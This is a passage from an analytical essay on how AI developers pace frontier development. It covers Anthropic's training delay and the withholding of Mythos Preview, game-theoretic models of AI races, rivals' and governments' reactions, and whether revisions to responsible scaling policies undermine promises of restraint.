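During the wait, Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. Two groups have estimated what this would achieve if the company did it for every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its results are not an independent check on Lifland's. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

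| Wait after each new model | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
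| 60 to 90 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

A repeated wait postpones these milestones by more than the one-off training delay because the lost time adds up from one model to the next. The effect is still modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. For example, if a model speeds up research by 20%, researchers who go without it for 14 days lose 2.8 days of work.

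The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He assumed that Anthropic would need six more generations of Claude to reach the decisive level of capability, which he considered optimistic. The six waits would total 84 days, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

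Anthropic's 14-day wait looks less odd beside other proposals for a first step. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published three weeks before the essay, suggested a legal minimum that would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The AI Futures Project has discussed letting only models at least nine months old take part in AI research. Anthropic's wait is near the short end of this range, though Amodei called it an experiment and said it may grow longer. If it had applied to Mythos Preview from February 24, it would have ended on March 10, four weeks before that model was announced.

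A delay's terms matter as much as its length. Annawang would bar every internal use except safety testing, and would start the delay when the developer gives an auditor a hash that identifies the exact version of the model. Anthropic's delay bars only research on capabilities and begins after training, so a developer could comply with it and still use unfinished versions of the model for that research beforehand. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. For instance, it is unclear whether a programmer could use the new model to fix the software that runs every experiment.

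According to the AI Futures Project's figures, the 14-day wait would slow dangerous capabilities more than the six-week training delay would, provided that Anthropic applied it to every model. The wait probably also costs the company less, because Anthropic could still sell the new model during it. A careless developer could afford to copy the wait, so it is weak evidence of caution, even though it may be the more useful measure.

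## What a withheld model tells rivals about its capabilities

A developer that says it is withholding a model because the model is dangerous is claiming both to be careful and to have built something powerful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, reported that Anthropic said both that the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks and that the company was restricting its release. A rival that doubts Anthropic's caution can still believe what it says about the model. The rival then learns that such a model is possible and that it may be behind Anthropic, so even sincere restraint could make the rival hurry.

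When a developer withholds a model, its claim to be cautious is hard to separate from its claim that the model is capable. The easiest way for a developer to show that it is giving something up by delaying a release is to show how good the model is. If Anthropic had published no evidence of Mythos Preview's abilities, rivals would have learned less, but outsiders would have had little reason to think Anthropic was giving anything up.

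Developers know that what they disclose can inform rivals. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on the company's training progress in November 2026, he admitted that "it gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for accepting a real disadvantage to itself.

Revealing strong capabilities can also discourage rivals. Willison (2026) quotes an October 2022 email in which Altman told OpenAI's board that releasing a capable model "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes it harder for new projects to raise money. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) reports that earlier research on patent races found similar reasons for firms to reveal their progress, including driving out risk-averse competitors.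 But a withheld model probably deters rivals less than a released one, because rivals can still sell to the customers who can't buy it.

### How knowing a rival's strength affects safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of a race to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so:

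score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins and avoids disaster. The paper calls *e* enmity. It measures how much a team minds losing, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

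Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do. For two teams and a *µ* of 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than a weak team wins. This knowledge therefore makes disaster more likely, but it can have the opposite effect when skill matters little and rivals are less hostile. If the importance of skill (*µ*) and the hostility between rivals (*e*) are both 0.5, it lowers the chance of disaster from 78% to 67%.

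An example with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 0.5 shows how an announcement could cause the problem. A leader has a capability of 1.5 and a trailing developer has 1.2, but neither knows the other's. Under the formulas, the leader chooses a safety level of 1 and the trailing developer chooses 0.8. Their scores are 0.5 and 0.4, so the leader wins and there is no disaster.

Suppose the leader now announces its model, and the trailing developer learns that it is 0.3 behind. It can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, which raises its score to just above 0.5. Winning at that safety level is worth about 0.7 to it, while letting the leader succeed is worth 0.5, so it cuts its safety. The chance of disaster rises from zero to about 30%.

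If the leader expects this, it will cut its own safety. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the trailing developer needs a safety level just below *s* − 0.3, so winning is worth about *s* − 0.3 to it and losing is worth 0.5*s*. These are equal when *s* is 0.6, so the cuts stop with the leader at 0.6 and the trailing developer at 0.3. The leader still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 40%.

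A large gap would have been safer. A developer with a capability of 0.6 would be 0.9 behind and would have to cut its safety below 0.1 to win. Winning with so little safety is worth less to it than the 0.5 it gets if the leader succeeds, so it would not try, and the leader could keep its safety at 1. In this model, an announcement is dangerous when it reveals a narrow lead. Epoch estimates that Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of GPT-5.5 at exploiting software flaws, which suggests a fairly narrow lead.

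### Races that small leads do not decide

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two competitors have scores *A* and *B*, then:

chance that the first wins = exp(*mA*) ÷ (exp(*mA*) + exp(*mB*))

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *m* is 0, the winner is random, and when *m* is very high, the better competitor almost always wins, as in the earlier model. When *m* is 6, a competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time.

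In one formal model of a technology race, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In a plotted example, public knowledge becomes the riskier of the two at a decisiveness of about 6. Below that, competitors who know they are close gain too little from cutting safety to justify the risk of an accident. Public knowledge can then make the race safer, because it prevents a competitor from wrongly believing that it is behind.

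The danger of announcing a withheld model therefore depends partly on how decisive the AI race is. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues noted that leading AI labs published results about their capabilities and still invested in safety, contrary to the earlier model's predictions. But in their paper, they expect races to be more decisive when a new technology improves on an existing one, which describes recent AI models fairly well. A lead of a few months doesn't win the market permanently, since customers can switch when a rival catches up, but it might look decisive to a developer that expects AI to start rapidly improving itself.

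A rival can also learn from the existence of a withheld model alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race to build superintelligence or agree to pause. Certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages them to race, while moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in more situations. An announcement that removes this uncertainty could encourage racing even if it doesn't reveal the size of the gap.

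Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with episodes from the Cold War. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. It then hurried, and launched its own about four months later. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also boasted about missiles, hoping to persuade the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. Believing it was behind, the United States built missiles faster. By 1961, when it discovered its mistake, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to do the same.

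These examples were chosen to fit a theory, and governments at the height of the Cold War were more hostile to each other than AI companies are. Still, the missile case suggests that an exaggerated claim can provoke rivals as much as a true one. If Anthropic had overstated what Mythos Preview could do, its competitors might have reacted the same way.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but increased their risk of a setback. Participants who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often. They were also more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and to switch to the safe option after their opponent had chosen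 it.

An announced delay may therefore encourage a rival to show similar restraint, but it may also make the rival speed up to close the gap. The evidence is tentative, because the experiment didn't support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses and they found these patterns afterwards in exploratory analysis. The opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor, while the effect of position was statistically significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) but not the other (p = 0.113). The participants also always knew their positions, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if the leader hadn't disclosed its lead.

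### What rivals did after Mythos Preview

The order of events makes it easy to credit Anthropic's announcement with too much.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 5 | OpenAI begins a pilot programme that relaxes its blocks for vetted security workers |
| March | OpenAI finishes pretraining the model it later calls GPT-5.5 |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| April 14 | OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders |
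| April 23 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to paying subscribers |
| May 7 | OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the US government has approved |
| July 21 | Google limits Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners |

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) launched a programme for vetting users two months before Anthropic announced restricted access to Mythos Preview, so OpenAI didn't copy the idea from Anthropic. OpenAI expanded the programme in April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it released only to selected users a week after Anthropic's announcement. It may have brought that expansion forward or changed how it presented it in response to Anthropic.

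OpenAI was also restricting something different. According to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), GPT-5.4-Cyber was a version of an existing model that refused fewer security requests, and the company planned to extend its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic, by contrast, had chosen about 50 organisations. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quoted Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, saying nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity".

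In May, OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its most permissive version, although the similarly capable GPT-5.5 was already on sale with safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explained that the restricted model was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only more permissive. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

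Anthropic's June launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 resembled OpenAI's arrangement. Anthropic could have copied OpenAI, but the similarity doesn't show that OpenAI influenced it, because Anthropic had already planned in April to add safeguards before a wide release.

The timing also doesn't show that Mythos Preview made OpenAI speed up. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic's announcement and only six weeks after GPT-5.4. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, took this timing as a sign of fierce competition. But The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reports that Altman had already told staff in a memo to expect the model in "a few weeks", so OpenAI would probably have launched it at about the same time anyway. Showing that OpenAI sped up would require evidence such as an earlier schedule with a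 later release date, or a safety test that OpenAI dropped.

OpenAI's April post shows that the company disagreed with Anthropic about safeguards, or at least was in a different position. OpenAI wrote that existing types of safeguard were good enough for a broad release of its current models, and it expected versions of them to be enough for its more powerful upcoming models. A week earlier, Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview because it wanted better safeguards. A company that is behind has a commercial reason to reach OpenAI's conclusion. But OpenAI had been training its models to handle security requests since GPT-5.2, so it may have had good grounds for confidence.

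Google came closer to copying Anthropic. It had initially favoured general-purpose Gemini models over specialised security ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI* reported, while taking part in Project Glasswing. Three months later it withheld a security model from most organisations, and TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google gave no date for a general release. But by then the US government had intervened in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases, so Google had another reason to be careful. Google could also restrict one specialised model without slowing down its general ones.

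### How officials responded

Anthropic's warning had a clearer effect on governments. According to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned major banks about Mythos Preview after the announcement. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

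Later that month, OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request, but said it did not want such government control to become the long-term default. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold, though it also cited uncertainty about unforeseen risks as a reason for a phased release. OpenAI restricted access in the same way as Anthropic, but it did so under government pressure, so the restriction is much weaker evidence of caution.

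More than timing connects this intervention with Mythos Preview. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that officials had grown increasingly concerned since Anthropic's warning. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, recalled that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Officials evidently took the claim about the model's power seriously, whatever they thought of Anthropic's caution. The announcement may therefore have delayed OpenAI's release by a few weeks by prompting the government to act, rather than by setting an example for OpenAI to follow.

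### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic announced its training delay on November 30, the same day that OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the plan would require labs to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

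Pachocki suggested common limits on November 22, eight days before Anthropic's delay, so the delay could not have prompted his proposal. His essay linked to Amodei's first call for a slowdown, made in September, which may have influenced OpenAI.

Pachocki wanted labs to agree not to go below a given perplexity until they could monitor AI behavior well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word fragment, in this case after pretraining and before later training. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76.

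Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. A limit on pretraining alone might lead labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought could be more dangerous.

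Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the most advanced models behave similarly, such a limit could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov warned that they may behave differently, especially if the limit pushed developers to improve models in other ways.

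The two companies each measure loss on their own private code, so their figures aren't comparable. Each can see how quickly the other's models have improved, but not which company is ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the gap in capability between developers leads them to cut safety. Outsiders can't make the comparison either. They would have to trust each company's report that it had stayed below the limit, unless independent evaluators could check. OpenAI's two essays named no such evaluators, while Kaplan's reply raised the idea of placing them inside the labs.

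By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed that some kind of limit might be useful, but OpenAI had not matched Anthropic's November delay. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but it followed a security failure.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called Amodei's plan for a federal law "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Sacks had also demanded in September that the labs slow down by themselves and stop asking for anything in return, as Constantin (2026) described it in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

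It is reasonable to suspect a leading company's motives when it calls for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when it first asked everyone to slow down. A company in front might want a law that made it harder for others to catch up, even if it cared nothing about safety. Established companies can also afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than newcomers.

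But a cautious company would probably ask for such a law too. In the economic model of *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. A firm in that position has good reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. So the request alone doesn't show whether a company is acting from caution or self-interest.

Amodei's proposed rules for the most advanced labs, including the wait of 60 to 90 days, would restrict Anthropic but not most small companies, so they would be an odd way to keep out newcomers. They could still help Anthropic preserve its lead over OpenAI and Google. Karpf noted that Altman and Elon Musk, who both run competing AI companies, responded favorably to the September plan. That is some evidence that they didn't expect it to benefit only Anthropic, though approving of an essay commits them to very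 little.

Sacks's demand for an unconditional delay is a useful test of sincerity, since such a delay is harder to explain as lobbying. Anthropic partly met the demand by starting its training delay without waiting for a law. As a policy, though, it would require each company to slow down without knowing whether its rivals will, and a cautious company might reasonably refuse.

### Holding a model back in silence

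A developer that keeps quiet about a withheld model gives its rivals no new reason to hurry, but it also gets no credit for caution and sets no example. *Racing to Ruin* suggests that if firms can't easily observe whether their rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that another will stop first. A company that stops secretly therefore leaves its rivals holding out.

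A withheld model is also difficult to keep secret. Rumors of the early Claude may have hastened the launch of ChatGPT, and a draft announcement of Mythos Preview leaked before Anthropic was ready. A leak can be worse than silence or an announcement, because rivals learn that a powerful model exists without learning that its developer is holding it back.

Anthropic said in April 2026 that it wanted software companies to fix flaws in their products, so it had to tell dozens of organisations about the model, including its partner Google, a direct competitor. It could still have told the public less. Defenders needed to know about the model's skill at hacking, but not its scores on graduate-level science questions, which were useful mainly to customers, investors and rivals.

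Delaying training can reveal less about a model's capabilities than withholding a finished model, because there is nothing yet to describe. When Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run in November, rivals learned that it expected the new model to need better security and alignment, but not how capable the model would be. They also learned that Anthropic would start at least six weeks late, which they could use to slow down or catch up, depending on how cautious they were.

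## Promises to hold back and whether they last

Rivals, recruits and regulators care about Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 mostly as a guide to what the company will do next time, when it may have much more to lose by waiting. Even a sincere delay can be a poor guide, because the company and its incentives may change.

### Why restraint by a growing power proves little

Yoder identifies three barriers to reassurance between states, and all three also make it hard to predict a state's later behavior from its present restraint.

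A rising power has good reason to behave well while it is weak. By the early 2000s, China had done little to challenge the American-led order. Some American observers pointed out that a China with hostile aims would have behaved the same way, because cooperation kept the United States from trying to contain it while its economy grew. Its behavior was therefore weak evidence of what it would do once it was stronger.

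States with good intentions also have to make sacrifices to reassure others, and they may leave those sacrifices to someone else. In the late 19th century, the United States protected its own industries while Britain upheld an open trading system. Britain struggled to tell whether the Americans opposed open trade or were leaving Britain to maintain it. Similarly, an AI developer that doesn't hold back a model may be careless, or it may care about the danger but be unable to withstand the losses from a delay.

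Observers often can't tell which concern motivated an act, and states take advantage of this. In the 1930s, Nazi Germany told the Allies that it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans. A company has a similar incentive to attribute a delay to whichever danger worries its audience most.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe a power-shift problem, in which penalties that look large today may be trivial compared with what a country could gain by breaking its word after AI has made it far more powerful. They also describe a type-shift problem. Standard signalling models assume that the sender's aims stay the same, but governments change, and so do the people in them. Adversaries may also suspect that the prospect of overwhelming power would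 make anyone more aggressive.

A developer that delays one model out of caution may still release a later one when the stakes are higher. In case (a) of the worked example about costly signals, a cautious developer gave up 80 in revenue to avoid harm it valued at 60 and gain a reputation worth 50, so it came out ahead by 30. If its next model is ten times as profitable and ten times as dangerous, but a good reputation is still worth 50, delaying yields 600 + 50 − 800 = −150, and the developer releases the model. It cares about harm as much as before, but the gap between lost revenue and avoided harm has grown from 20 to 200, which is more than its reputation is worth.

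A delayed release also becomes weaker evidence of caution over time, because a company's aims can change. Suppose observers think a company has a 0.8 chance of being cautious after it delays a release, and one in ten cautious companies stops being cautious each year. If no careless companies become cautious, the observers' estimate should fall to 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.52, after four years.

### What carries over from states to companies

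The power-shift problem applies to AI companies at least as strongly as to states, because companies can grow much faster. Anthropic had roughly fifty people when it held back the first Claude in 2022. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company sold shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A company's aims can also change quickly if a dispute removes several directors within days, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

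A government can punish a company for breaking a promise, but nobody can reliably punish a powerful state. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained by it. But when a company promises to hold back a dangerous model, it makes that promise to people the model would endanger, and they can vote for laws to enforce it.

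Some promises are also easier to keep because they cover a short time. Patell and Guest observe that reassurance may need to last only until the strategic situation changes. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, defenders needed the company to hold back for a few months while they fixed their software, which left little time for its aims to change. A promise to stop before building superintelligence would have to hold when breaking it was most tempting. A company that expected to become dominant by then might also stop caring about its reputation.

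Yoder mentions that a state can contain a rising power to a limited extent no matter how well it behaves. The rising power then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so its friendly behavior is more informative. Regulators could similarly inspect every leading developer, including those with good reputations, so that a careless company would gain less by delaying a release just to look cautious.

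### OpenAI after GPT-2

Three years after OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2 in stages, it launched ChatGPT in a hurry. The staged release was a poor guide to how quickly OpenAI would release later models.

Withholding GPT-2 had lost OpenAI almost no revenue, but by 2022 the company was selling access to its models and feared that a rival would launch first. Several of the people who signed the GPT-2 announcement had also left to help found Anthropic, so a partly different group launched ChatGPT.

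However, the two decisions may be more consistent than they look. ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's own servers, whereas the company could not take back GPT-2's weights once it published them. When OpenAI next prepared to publish a language model's weights, in 2025, it delayed the release for safety tests. Its restraint in 2019 therefore predicted how it would treat other irreversible releases somewhat better than it predicted its behavior in general.

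### What Anthropic said about pushing the frontier

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and advertised its largest version as better than its competitors on most of the common tests. This surprised people who thought the company had promised not to release models more capable than any already available.

Much of the evidence for such a promise comes from conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed after talking to Amodei that the company had made this commitment. The writer Gwern spoke to Amodei in late October 2022, while Anthropic was still holding back Claude, and got a similar impression: that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would offer the public only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to move first. Its first two public models fitted that description, since both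 were weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

There is less evidence in writing. In its March 2023 essay on AI safety, Anthropic said that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, but this statement did not set a rule about releases. Amodei said on a podcast that the company shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building much bigger models than others were, but that it should work with models reasonably close to the best. Meanwhile, a leaked presentation to investors predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

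The presentation sounds like a plan to race, though it doesn't strictly contradict what Gwern heard, because a company could train the best model in the world and sell only a weaker one. Sceptics doubted that investors would put billions of dollars into a company that had promised never to have the best product. Gwern replied that OpenAI had raised large sums while telling investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

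Anthropic's defenders argued that people often say what they plan to do under present conditions without promising to do it whatever happens, and that worried observers may have heard the promise they hoped for. An Anthropic employee recalled that, before joining, he had understood the company's strategy as thinking carefully about each release, not as a ban on advancing the state of the art. Some defenders also doubted that Claude 3 had advanced it much, since on many tests the model was only slightly better than the year-old GPT-4, and a newer version of GPT-4 beat it on some.

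The critics' best reply was that several quite different people had misunderstood Anthropic in the same way over a long period, and that the misunderstanding helped the company, because engineers worried about an AI race would rather work for a company that seemed to be staying out of one. The critics also complained that Anthropic had not corrected the impression before Claude 3 or explained afterwards whether its policy had changed.

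Outsiders can't settle who is right without a record of the conversations, which is a reason to give such assurances little weight. A promise constrains a company only if somebody can show that the company has broken it. Anthropic could release Claude 3 without breaking any published rule, so it lost only the trust of people who remembered the assurances differently.

### What a published condition adds

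A developer can avoid this kind of dispute by publishing in advance the conditions under which it will train or release a model. In the example with stakes ten times as high, a cautious developer would be 150 better off releasing the model, but it would wait if it would lose 200 by breaking a published promise. An incautious developer would gain 750 by releasing (800 in revenue minus 50 in reputation), so a penalty of 200 would not stop it. A published condition can therefore help a cautious developer stay cautious as the stakes rise, even if the penalty for breaking it is too small to restrain an incautious one.

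The penalty also has to be likely. If the developer thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone could prove a breach, the expected penalty falls from 200 to 100, and even the cautious developer releases the model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each would require. Under the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures couldn't keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, confirms that the commitment covered both development and deployment. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

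### The end of the unilateral pledge

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Before February 2026 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or deployment | Anthropic must delay only in certain situations, which depend on its rivals |
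| Which risk matters | The risk from Anthropic's own models | The risk from the industry as a whole |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | Requirements for each level of capability | Public goals on which Anthropic grades itself |

The new text requires a delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic is about to build a model that could dramatically speed up research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay as needed to match them.

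Neither situation is likely to arise often. Amodei has said that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a large lead. A single careless competitor would rule out the other. The new policy therefore requires no delay in the case that worries people most, a close race in which at least one company is reckless.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the company had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had done less about AI safety than the company had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide some future safeguards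 on its own. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. According to Semafor, an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A cautious company might reasonably make this argument, since it may gain little safety by stopping alone. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so either it misjudged how they and governments would behave, or it made a promise it should have known it might not keep.

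Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, but the old policy did change what the company did for more than two years. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, which it put into use in May 2025 as part of stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some now considered every AI company's safety commitments worthless, which goes too far given that record. However, the policy ended before the safeguards became very expensive.

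### When the rules changed

Anthropic has tended to loosen its rules around the time they became inconvenient. Anthropic keeps a public history of the policy, which includes three examples:

- In 2024 it finished a set of safety evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months.
- In May 2025, the month in which it activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.
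- On February 10, 2026, it wrote that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the policy.

If a company loosens a rule whenever the rule starts to constrain it, outsiders have little basis for predicting what the company will do under pressure, even if each change is sensible. This pattern could be innocent, because a company often discovers that a rule is badly written only when it first has to apply it. The three-day delay also did little harm, and Anthropic reported these changes and lapses itself.

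Other changes have favored caution. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Earlier that month it had clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. Five days later, it announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview from the public, although no rule required it to.

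Anthropic abandoned a promise of restraint in February but still chose to hold back in April. Because the April decision was voluntary, it is better evidence of what the company wanted at the time than obeying a rule would have been, since even a careless company may obey a rule to avoid a penalty. It is a worse guide to the future, because the company could also choose to release its next model.

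### Who decides whether a developer has kept its word

Under the February 2026 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) decide whether the company has assessed a risk adequately and whether to go ahead. The board and the Trust must also approve if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous. This check is useful because that argument would justify releasing almost anything if the industry were reckless enough. But the people who apply it still work for the company or were chosen under its rules.

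The same two executives can propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but need not give advance notice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8, the ninth version in less than three years and the fifth since February. Rewrites are somewhat embarrassing because critics can see what changed, but they apparently don't cost the company much, since it completed the largest share sale in history nine months after dropping its pledge.

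A developer can also write an escape clause into the policy from the start. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to relax its safeguards if another company released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm the release, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other company. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was vaguer. It said the company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Even Anthropic's old pledge had an exception, because a footnote added in October 2024 let the company consider lowering its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards.

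Such clauses make a promise more believable in one respect, because a company is more likely to keep a promise that doesn't require it to fall behind. But they also make the promise weaker evidence that the company is cautious. If every developer will hold back only while its rivals do, one release can end the commitment for all of them, and a careless company can make the promise confident that somebody else will release first. OpenAI's conditions partly address this by requiring the company to explain itself publicly and stay ahead of the rival on safety.

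### What outside reviewers can add

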